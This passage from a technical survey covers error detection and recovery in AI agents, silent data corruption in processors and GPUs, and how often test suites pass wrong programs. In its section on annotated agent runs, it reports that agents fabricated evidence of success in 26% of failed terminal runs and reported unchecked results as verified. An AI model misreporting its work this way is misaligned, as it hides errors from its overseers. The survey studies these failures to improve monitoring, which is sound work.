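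Training on recovery examples raised the agent's average recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.33%. After training, it recovered from 16.2% of errors with no delay, 14.3% after a delay of 5 steps, 9.7% after 10 and 5.0% after 15, but from none after 20 or 25. Its success rate from a clean start on the same benchmark rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of successful runs raised clean-start success to 13.8% but left recovery at 0.35%, so the recovery examples themselves made the difference.

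The team also gave the trained model failures from Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B. Including its own failures, the model recovered from 11 of 194 errors at 15 steps and none of 151 at 20. The drop is much clearer than in the untrained models and comes just where the crucial screenshot reaches the edge of the memory. This supports the memory explanation, although the states at 20 steps may also be harder to recover from.

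In another version of the training, the team skipped the checks that kept the synthetic tasks consistent. Average recovery rose further, to 13.0%, but success from a clean start fell to 17.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the agent redoing earlier work indiscriminately. That habit helps when every test state contains an error, but it wastes effort and can cause damage when the earlier work was correct. A recovery benchmark should therefore include some error-free states to measure false alarms.

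Other recent methods also train on restored failures. *ReTerm* (2026) uses about 10,000 recoveries that a stronger model produced from a command-line agent's own failed runs. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps in ordinary runs. Its method restarts failed runs with a hint, rewards the agent if the result improves, and removes the hint when updating the model. This improved average performance on two tool-use benchmarks. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) instead trains agents to rewind the environment, which can remove accumulated damage, but only where the software allows rewinding.

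## Field records: hidden errors in disks, memory and processors

In the injection and delayed-repair experiments, the experimenters knew where each error was. Field records cover errors that occur spontaneously in working machines. Operators learn of such an error only when something detects it, so the records usually give the date an error was detected, not the date it occurred.

### Unreadable disk sectors

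Disks store data in small blocks called sectors. A latent sector error is an unreadable sector, perhaps damaged by a scratch, that nothing has yet tried to read. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2007), in *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives*, examined 1.53 million drives in storage systems made by NetApp. Schroeder, Damouras and Gill, who later analysed part of the same data in *Understanding latent sector errors and how to protect against them*, report that 3.45% of the drives developed such errors during the 32-month study, and that larger drives were more likely to. A background scrubber, which typically read each disk every two weeks, found more than 60% of the errors before an application encountered them.

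Latent sector errors are most dangerous while an array is rebuilding a failed disk. If 3.45% of drives develop errors at a steady rate over 32 months, and scrubbing finds each error after a week, the chance that one of the seven surviving disks in the earlier eight-disk array has an unreadable sector is about 0.17%. This is more than four times the chance that a second disk fails during the one-day rebuild, although an unreadable sector may mean losing only a few sectors of data. Without scrubbing, the chance of an unreadable sector would reach about 22% after 32 months.

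The errors are far from independent. Schroeder and colleagues studied about 47,000 drives that had at least one error. In 55–85% of these drives, depending on the model, all errors in the following year occurred within a single two-week period. Between 20% and 60% of errors had another error within ten sectors. A single event, such as a scratch, probably causes most of a drive's errors.

Models that assume independent errors can therefore overestimate how well a scheme protects data. Earlier work had predicted that interleaved parity, a low-overhead way to store extra recovery information within each disk, would be almost as reliable as the best available codes. On the field data, the best codes did about ten times better than interleaved parity when the protected groups of sectors were large.

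### Scrubbing when errors cluster

In simulations based on the field data, Schroeder and colleagues found almost no benefit from making a scrubber search the surrounding area faster after it finds an error, even though errors cluster. An ordinary scrubber reads the disk in order, so it soon reaches the neighbouring errors anyway, and most of the delay comes before it finds the first one.

Staggered scrubbing shortens that first wait. It divides the disk into regions and reads a small piece of each, then the next piece of each. When it finds an error, it scrubs the whole region at once. Suppose a scratch damages a continuous quarter of one region. With a two-week cycle, an ordinary scrubber takes seven days on average to reach it, and a staggered one takes about four. The two methods take equally long to find a single bad sector.

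In the simulations, staggered scrubbing cut the mean detection time by 10–20% for cycles of one to two weeks, with the same amount of reading. This result depends on when the errors occurred, which nobody knows. If errors found in the same cycle had arisen independently, the gain would shrink to 2–5%. Schroeder and colleagues consider that unlikely because the errors were so close together.

### Processors that miscalculate

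A disk reports an error when it cannot read a bad sector, but a defective processor can return a wrong number and keep running, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) describe a processor at Meta that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database. They also cite a 2021 report from Google of similar faults. They put the rate of such defects at about one in 1,000 devices, whereas earlier studies, which concentrated on radiation, had assumed about one fault in a million devices.

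Ordinary checks miss these faults because the defect is in a part of the circuit without checking logic, so nothing appears in the system logs. Error-correcting memory does not help, since it stores the wrong result with check bits that match it. The fault may affect only certain numbers. In an illustration by Dixit and colleagues, a processor multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but gets 10 for 3 times 4. The fault can also depend on voltage, temperature and age. One device ran the same calculation correctly every day for six months before it failed.

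Meta searches for defective processors in two ways. Fleetscanner tests machines that are already out of service for maintenance, while Ripple runs very short tests alongside live work. For one family of processor defects, the results were:

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Average test length | About 1 minute | About 0.04 seconds |
| Share of all detected defects | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this method found | 23% | 7% |
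| Time to find the 70% that both detect | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Fleetscanner has higher coverage because it can run longer and more disruptive tests. Ripple finds some defects that appear only when a processor switches rapidly between tests and other work. Ripple is faster because it spreads its testing over the fleet in far smaller pieces. It does this without using more machine time. Over roughly three years, Ripple used 100 million machine-seconds a month, compared with about 110 million for Fleetscanner.

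Meta (2022) reports that Fleetscanner tested each machine about once every 180 days. If the tests were evenly spaced, a new defect would go untested for 90 days on average. Meta (2025) reports that the interval had fallen to 45–60 days, which cuts that average to about 23–30 days. Meta still considers this too slow for some corruptions.

### Defective chips at Google

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres cause silent corruption. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better despite more testing by manufacturers.

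In Google's tests, the median defective processor gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of checking. If errors came at random at that rate, the same tests would have to run continuously for about five months to have a 95% chance of detecting the defect. Short tests therefore have to target the calculations that a defect is likely to disturb.

On one widely used platform, Google found its defective machines, including those that crashed without corrupting data, in four ways:

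| Method | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| Tests before the machine entered service | 12% |
| Tests after it entered service | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks within application software | 10% |

Each row counts only machines that the methods above it missed. The third method looks for signs such as repeated operating system crashes on the same processor core. Further tests confirmed silent corruption in more than 70% of the cores that this crash rule flagged. The rule works because many defective chips also crash, so it would miss a chip that only gives wrong answers.

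Application checks can catch corruption from any of these chips. Spanner is a Google database that handles more than a billion queries per second. *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* (2022) reports that Spanner detects or prevents silent corruption several times a week, and that some errors still go undetected.

### Corruption while training language models

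Training a large language model can use thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, for weeks or months. The GPUs constantly exchange results, so one defective chip can corrupt the whole run. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, cite reports of silent corruption every one to two weeks in Google's training clusters, and figures from Meta that imply about one case every eight days on 16,000 GPUs.

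In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the rate at ByteDance with Aegis, a detector that runs during training. To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, Aegis adds up each row of C and compares the sums with A multiplied by the row sums of B, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Other checks compare results that the training software already calculates twice. If a result looks suspicious, Aegis confirms the error later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

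Aegis slowed training by 0.86% and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so counting only visible failures would have underestimated the rate by a factor of six. One incident came from a flipped bit in GPU memory that the error-correcting hardware did not report.

Lei and colleagues also retested eight machines with known faults. Aegis detected all eight, using ten training runs on each, but the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected only two. The comparison is biased against the manufacturer's tests, because every machine had passed offline screening before it entered service. Lei and colleagues cite another study in which such tests found about 70% of faulty machines. Even repeated tests may miss a fault. On one defective GPU, only one of 50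 identical training runs went wrong.

Engineers usually monitor training through the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, but it is a poor detector of corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on faulty and healthy machines and found that the loss stayed similar while the models' parameters drifted apart. On defective GPUs at ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found wrong intermediate values well before the loss changed. Even when the loss jumps, it can mislead engineers, who may spend days or weeks looking for a software bug.

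Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that repeating the latest training step could effectively limit the damage when a detector flagged a harmful update. This remedy works only if the error is detected almost immediately. However, Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defective GPU visibly disturbs the loss in only one step in 10,000, at least ten saved checkpoints may be corrupted before anyone notices.

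Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that common synthetic tests missed more than 60% of them. Their diagnosis system, SDCHunter, replays the original training work on different groups of GPUs and looks for the first difference between the runs. It cut the time to identify a faulty GPU from days to under an hour, not counting the time before somebody suspects a problem.

Of the confirmed cases, 25% were detected before the GPUs entered service, another 25% within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late cases to ageing, and report that error rates typically rose once a GPU had started to fail. But some of these GPUs could have been defective for months before detection, so we cannot tell from the dates alone whether a fault developed late or had a long detection latency.

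### Defects that no check finds

Field records provide the real faults and fault rates that injection experiments lack, but the total number of faults is unknown. Meta's 93% coverage figure for Fleetscanner is a percentage of the defects that at least one of Meta's tests found. It leaves out any defects that all the tests missed, so the true coverage is at most 93%.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many defects Ripple and Fleetscanner both missed. Of every 100 defects detected, Ripple found 77, and Fleetscanner also found 70 of those 77. If the two methods detect defects independently, Fleetscanner finds about 70/77, or 91%, of all defects. It found 93 of the 100, so the estimated total is 93/0.91, or about 102, which means the two methods together missed about two.

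The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a defect that is hard for one test to trigger may be hard for the other too. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 defective processors, and two detectors each find 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective processors | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Found by detector A | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Found by detector B | 720 | 20 | 740 |
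| Found by both | 648 | 2 | 650 |
| Found by neither | 8 | 162 | 170 |

Together, the detectors find 830 processors. Dividing 740 by 830 gives each detector an apparent coverage of 89%. Capture-recapture lowers this only to 650/740, or 88%, and estimates that about 12 processors escape both detectors. In fact, 170 do, and each detector's true coverage is 74%.

The estimate can also err in the other direction if the detectors tend to find different defects, as Fleetscanner and Ripple partly do. It also leaves out defects that neither detector can trigger. If Meta had 100 such defects for every 100 it found, its table would be the same, but Fleetscanner's true coverage would be below 47%.

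A fall in the number of defects found is weak evidence that few remain. Mitra and colleagues report that many times Google's tests seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer defective chips, until further testing revealed numerous others. At ByteDance, other checks found one faulty GPU that Aegis had missed because it did not monitor the part of the model where the error arose. Lei and colleagues replayed whole training jobs and found no others, but they do not rule out further undetected cases.

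This bias is smaller for unreadable disk sectors, because a scrubber can read the entire disk. An error that appears between two complete scrubs can stay hidden for at most about two weeks. No test can run every possible calculation on a processor at every voltage and temperature, so we can't get a similar limit from the records for how long a defective processor can go unnoticed.

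## Annotated agent runs: when errors start, lock in and show

An agent's trajectory contains every step, unlike the field records of hardware errors, so annotators can mark where a failed run went wrong. Four studies from the second half of 2026 did this for agents working on command lines, software repositories, desktops and the web.

### The runs and the annotators

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* introduces TRAVERSE, a collection of runs in which people marked the first mistake. *When to Intervene?* uses ReInBench, a collection of errors with the steps at which agents recognised and resolved them. Wang and colleagues traced failures of multi-agent systems.

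| Study | Date | Sample | Models running the tasks | Who made the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | July | 1,184 failed and 610 successful terminal runs | Seven from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 drafted them, two people decided |
| *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* | September | 2,518 runs: 1,851 terminal, 565 software, 102 science | Mostly GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models from 2025 | Two people, with a third for disagreements |
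| *When to Intervene?* | October | 1,403 errors in 986 desktop and 273 web runs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 | Two models proposed them, three researchers decided |
| Wang and colleagues | November | 95 failed multi-agent runs | Systems in collections published in 2025 | Claude |

The human annotators in the Terminal-Bench study agreed almost perfectly on when errors occurred, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But both annotators of a run started from the same draft by a language model, which probably raised their agreement. TRAVERSE's annotators reached 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. The ReInBench researchers could see the models' proposals, and their paper gives no agreement figure. Wang and colleagues didn't have people repeat the annotation, but they compared it with existing human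 labels.

Much stronger models now exist. The systems in the Terminal-Bench study completed between 19% and 45% of their tasks, whereas *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a later version of the benchmark. Newer agents presumably make fewer of the errors described here, and those they still make may be of a different kind.

The two largest samples also overlap. About 71% of the runs in the Terminal-Bench study come from CodeTracer, a public collection that TRAVERSE also uses. Agreement between these two studies should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

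### Where errors start

For each failed run, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error (the one that determined the failure), the point of lock-in, and the first visible sign of a problem. The median decisive error came at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. In TRAVERSE, the median first mistake in failed terminal runs also came at step 7. In failed software runs, it came at step 14, although those runs were not longer than the terminal runs.

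In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that the critical error often came in the middle or later part of a run. The 486 failures they studied come from customer-service and software tasks, in which agents first spend many steps questioning the user or exploring the code. An agent is unlikely to make a decisive mistake about a program before opening it. The claim that agents go wrong early therefore holds for terminal tasks, but not in general.

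The position of an error also depends on what annotators look for. Wang and colleagues marked the earliest fault that led to the failure, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Most of their runs already had a human label for the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The two labels matched in 40 of 88 runs. In 37, the fault came earlier than the human label, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step acted on it. In the other 11, the fault came later. A three-step difference matters because many errors lock in sooner than that.

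In 57.9% of failures in the Terminal-Bench study, the decisive error came from ignoring, forgetting or misreading information the agent already had or could easily have checked, rather than from a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption. In one run, the system reported that `sudo` was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory it had been asked for, and created it somewhere else.

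Errors that start a failure also differ from those that are easiest to see. In TRAVERSE, reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A monitor that looks for failed commands will therefore often find the consequences of an earlier error.

### The fix window

The median time of lock-in in the Terminal-Bench study was step 12, five steps after the median decisive error. Yet the median fix window was only one step. Both figures can be right, because the difference between two medians is not generally the median of the differences. Five invented runs reproduce all three numbers:

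| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Fix window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Runs A and B go wrong early but stay recoverable for a long time, which moves the median lock-in later. Most of the recovery windows are still short.

The real recovery windows are just as uneven. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 39.1% of the 1,184 decisive errors locked in immediately, 17.0% after one or two steps, 23.7% after three to ten, and 20.2% after more than ten. The mean window must be at least 3.1 steps, three times the median.

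A constant chance of lock-in cannot produce this pattern. If 39% of open errors locked in at each step, only about 0.4% would stay open for more than ten steps, which would be five runs rather than the 239 observed. The data look more like the earlier example in which half of the errors become permanent at once and the rest much later. A detector that always took three steps to flag an error could have saved at most about 44% of these runs.

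These windows probably understate how long errors stay repairable. They come only from failed runs, but 71% of the successful runs also contained at least one error, and the agents recovered from it, typically in five steps. Those errors stayed repairable for at least as long as the repair took, but the median of one step excludes them. Zhao and colleagues also say explicitly that lock-in means only that they did not see the agent recover after that point in that run, not that recovery was impossible.

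### When errors show

Zhao and colleagues define the observability lag as the number of steps from lock-in to the first visible sign of the error. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. The error locked in at step 6, when the agent began building the site in the wrong directory. The first visible sign came at step 23, when the system returned a message that the directory was not a repository. The fix window was therefore four steps (2 to 6), and the observability lag was 17 (6 to 23).

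Across failed runs with a visible sign, the median first sign came at around step 16, about nine steps after the median decisive error. This gap is a difference between medians, so it is not the typical detection latency. It also excludes failures that never produced a visible sign, which would make the typical wait longer if counted. The lag can also be negative, because a sign may appear while the error is still repairable.

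An error signal helps only if the agent responds to it. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed ones. Part of this gap may come from how responses were counted. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and lock-in often comes after only a dozen steps. The signals in failed runs may also have been harder to interpret.

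Only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly after lock-in. The rest continued, and the largest share of the wasted steps, 39%, came from runs in which the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after lock-in. An agent's own report late in a failed run can therefore hide the error from its supervisor.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a subtler sign, which was any observation or message before the failure that contradicted the agent's mistaken belief. They found one in 68 of the 95 runs (72%). Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 19, they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 32 runs, the evidence was there before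 the agent made the mistake, so a careful enough reader could have prevented the error instead of detecting it later.

This 72% may overestimate what a monitor could catch, because the annotator knew that the run had failed and could search the log for a sentence that contradicted the error. A monitor would have to recognise that sentence among many others that turn out not to matter. Something flagged a deviation in only 31% of the runs, and no response fully removed the error.

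Some of these failures had little to do with an agent's attention. The model provider's content filter stopped more than half of the 29 runs from one system, and the surrounding software then printed final answers that no agent had produced.

### Noticing and recovering

The 30.5% recovery rate mentioned at the start comes from TRAVERSE. It counts runs in which the agent made a first mistake but still solved the task. According to a language-model judge, the agent never acknowledged its first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that had one. When agents did notice, they usually did so because the environment had printed an error message. They caught the mistake without one in only about one run in seven.

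The recovery rate leaves out many failures, because in 43% of failed runs the annotators found no single first mistake:

| | First mistake marked | No single first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 343 | About 807 |
| Failed | About 780 | 588 |

Counting the 588 failures in the second column as errors without recovery would lower the rate from 30.5% to about 20%.

The average also hides a large difference between tasks. In software runs, agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks. In terminal runs, which the paper calls "computer use", they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* attributes this to feedback from the environment. A software project often comes with tests that fail when the code is wrong and pass once the agent has fixed it. An agent can use these results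 to reach a correct solution without realising where it went wrong. Many terminal tasks have no comparable check, so an agent may know that something is wrong but be unable to confirm a fix.

Within each kind of task, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery. About three-quarters of the software runs recovered either way, while terminal runs recovered 18% of the time if the agent noticed and 16% if it did not. Combining the two groups would be misleading, because agents notice more mistakes in the terminal tasks, where they rarely recover. Suppose there are 100 runs of each kind, and agents notice 24 of the software mistakes and 75 of the terminal ones. The combined recovery rate would be about 32% after noticed mistakes and 60% after unnoticed ones, which would make noticing look harmful.

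The feedback explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the feedback within a task. The software and terminal tasks may also differ in difficulty, and in the software tasks annotators may have marked more harmless steps as mistakes. The paper describes its findings on recovery and differences between domains as directional.

The recovery rates from ReInBench are higher, at 54.8% for desktop errors and 32.8% for web errors, because they count whether the agent resolved a particular error, not whether it solved the task. The median recovery took three steps in web tasks and two on the desktop, and the slowest web recovery took 48. Agents typically recognized an error about one step after it occurred. The time from recognition to repair varied much more, so the long delays came largely from repairing errors that the agent had already recognized.

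Recovery rates also varied by model. On desktop tasks in which all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%. The difference between the two Claude models suggests that the recovery rate can improve considerably between generations. The gap between desktop and web tasks is harder to interpret, because the web runs all came from GPT-5 in a different agent framework. Their records also contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

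ReInBench treats an error as unrecovered if it is still there when the run ends. An error on the last step, which the agent had no time to repair, therefore counts the same as one that lasted for 50 steps. The medians of two and three steps include only errors that agents resolved, so they don't measure how long the other errors would have lasted.

Most errors in failed runs are also temporary. In a sample of 50 failures, Qi and colleagues found 381 errors, of which 50 were critical. Agents later repaired 61.9% of the other 331, while 31.4% persisted to the end. The remaining 6.6%, such as a miscount that no later decision used, were never repaired but had no effect. A detector that reported every error in these runs would raise more than seven alarms per run on average, and more than half would be for errors that the agents repaired on their own.

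### Wrong steps in a row

TRAVERSE's annotators labelled every step of the software and terminal runs. In software runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Wrong steps therefore came in short bursts, averaging 1.7 steps in software runs and 2.4 in terminal runs.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* interprets this as errors spreading from one step to the next. That surely happens, but the percentages alone do not prove it, because a wrong step may only be a sign that the task is too hard for the agent. Suppose 90% of runs have a 1% chance of a wrong step, 10% have a 40% chance, and no step affects any other. A wrong step would then follow a correct one about 3.5% of the time and a wrong one about 33% of the time, not far from the software figures.

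A correct step also doesn't mean that an earlier error is gone. An agent building a website in the wrong directory can write good pages for a dozen steps. In about 84% of TRAVERSE's failed software and terminal runs, the annotators labelled the final step correct. The step labels measure how often agents make new mistakes, but they give much less information about how long old ones remain.

### What labels made in hindsight cannot show

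An annotator who reads a finished run can say that a step was wrong and that the run later failed, but can't observe whether the run would have succeeded without that step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label on a finished run cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They want researchers to restore the agent to a point in the middle of the run, change only the part of its history thought to have caused the failure, and let it continue.

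Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels in a similar way. They took 47 failed software runs by a Qwen model, restarted the agent 15,576 times from many points in those runs, and measured how often it went on to succeed. If a labelled step had lost the task, the success rate should have dropped there. It did not drop at 66% of the first mistakes that four language models had marked using TRAVERSE's definition, or at five of the ten human-labelled steps that the team tested.

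With as few as 16 restarts on each side of a label, this method can miss small drops, but it would usually catch a large one. Only four of the 95 distinct steps that the models had marked showed a drop of 20 percentage points or more. The human evidence is much weaker because it comes from one annotator, and TRAVERSE's own labels come from different runs. Even so, the result raises doubts about the 72% recovery rate in software, because some of those agents may have "recovered" from steps that had never put the task at risk.

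A step can also be correctly labelled as an error even if the success rate does not drop there. Suppose an agent misreads a requirement at step 10 every time it attempts a task. Its chance of success is already zero at step 9, so restarts show no drop at step 10, even though a correct reading there would have saved the run. Shen and colleagues measure where a run became worse than the agent's usual behaviour, which can differ from where a correction would have saved it.

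In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test corrections by restoring a failed run, replacing one action, and letting the same agent continue. Because the agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt anyway, they subtract its success rate when it repeats the original action. On 62 failures in a simulated back office, the best model's replacement actions raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. They also point out that a run can have several valid repair points, so an annotator's single "decisive step" may be only one of them.

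Many failures may not have a decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Consistent with this, 43% of TRAVERSE failures had no single first mistake. Detection latency is poorly defined for such runs because there is no clear starting point for measuring it.

Restarts can also give a firmer estimate of when a run is lost. Shen and colleagues looked for the point after which they could say with statistical confidence that the success rate stayed below 15%. This point came a median of six steps after the largest drop. That gap is longer than the one-step fix window in the Terminal-Bench study, but the agents, tasks and definitions differ, and the chance of success was already falling during those six steps.

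An experiment that restarts agents partway through a run should check that an unchanged restart matches the original run, not only that restarts match each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position of the random-number generator, so the restored runs had different tool failures from the original. Saving that position removed every difference.

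## Detector tests: how many wrong programs a test suite catches

A coding agent has several automatic error detectors. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and an error message reports a crash. Neither catches a program that runs without crashing but gives the wrong answer. Tests can, because they compare the program's results on chosen inputs with the expected ones. Such feedback may be why agents in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* recovered more often in software tasks than in terminal tasks.

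The strength of a test suite is the probability that a wrong program fails it, and the false-pass rate, f, is the probability that a wrong program passes. A suite that catches 90% of wrong programs has a strength of 0.9 and an f of 0.1. Like a coverage factor, f depends on the mix of errors. Rerunning an unchanged suite does not lower f.

### Planting bugs to measure strength

Programmers often report line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, but tests that run every line can still miss bugs. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, but the programmer writes "more than $100". Tests with orders of $50 and $200 run every line and pass. Only an order of exactly $100 reveals the bug. A test can also run a line without checking the result, and then it catches only crashes.

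Mutation testing measures strength more directly. A tool plants a small bug in a correct program, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus, and runs the tests. It repeats this with many bugs. If 90 of 100 altered programs, or mutants, fail the tests, the estimated strength is 0.9. The tester has to leave out changes that don't affect what the program does. Mutation testing is a form of fault injection, so Popov and Strigini's objection applies. The planted bugs may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

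Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used mutants to find gaps in the tests of SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a real issue in an open-source Python project. An agent writes a patch, or code change, for each issue, and hidden tests check it. A language model wrote extra tests, which caught at least one previously passing patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198. The model then wrote mutants, which were plausible but wrong patches, and tests to catch the ones that still passed. This raised the number to 251, so unexecuted lines were a small part of the problem. These mutants cannot be used to estimate f, because the team looked for ones that the existing tests missed.

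### The limit on retrying

Suppose an agent writes a program from scratch, runs the tests, and starts again if any test fails. Each attempt is correct with probability p. A correct program always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability f. An attempt then passes with probability p + (1 − p)f, and the probability that a passing program is correct is

p/(p + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. The tenth attempt is no more likely to be correct than the first, so a program that passes on the tenth attempt is just as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first.

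| Chance that an attempt is correct (p) | f = 0.36 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Retrying still helps. At p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, a single attempt gives a correct program 30% of the time and a wrong one that passes the tests 7% of the time. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 81% and 19%. The agent no longer fails visibly, but it delivers a wrong program almost three times as often.

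The limit disappears if f is zero. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) use a four-stage Markov chain to model a language model working with a formal verifier, a program that checks mathematically whether code meets a specification. Each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ. The process always ends in verified code, after 4/δ attempts on average, or eight at δ = 0.5. More than 90,000 simulated trials matched the formula, but the simulations shared its assumptions, so they confirm only the arithmetic. Even a perfect verifier cannot check whether the specification describes what the user wanted.

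Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much larger test suites to judge whether those programs were correct. The larger suites came from EvalPlus, a 2023 project that had shown how weak the original tests were. These suites had faults too, so Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP problems for which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, mainly because of a bug in how the suite compared answers.

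Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. As a result, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. The formula predicts this pattern even if the tests are equally strong against every model, because a larger share of passing programs are wrong when p is lower. The result therefore doesn't show that weaker models make errors that are harder to detect.

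Differences in difficulty make retrying riskier than the formula suggests. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of the problems as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. They put f at 0.25. These figures imply the following results:

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program that passes | Nothing passes |
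|---|---|---|---|
| One | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% |

Among programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are correct. With unlimited attempts, only 72% of passing programs are correct, because most later attempts are at hard problems, where a passing program is correct only 37% of the time. The agent should stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one if a wrong program does twice as much harm. Current models would solve nearly all of these problems on the first attempt, but the same reasoning applies to any task on which they still usually fail.

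### How many wrong patches pass SWE-bench

Researchers have audited the tests of SWE-bench Verified several times. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case in which an agent's patch and the human solution behaved differently. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. They also found that the software that reads the test logs sometimes treated other text as the name of a test. Correcting this fault exposed 79 wrong patches.

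Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the team ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. Generated tests then showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human solution. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the team inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

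*SWE-ABS* reports a higher figure of 19.8%. Its added tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

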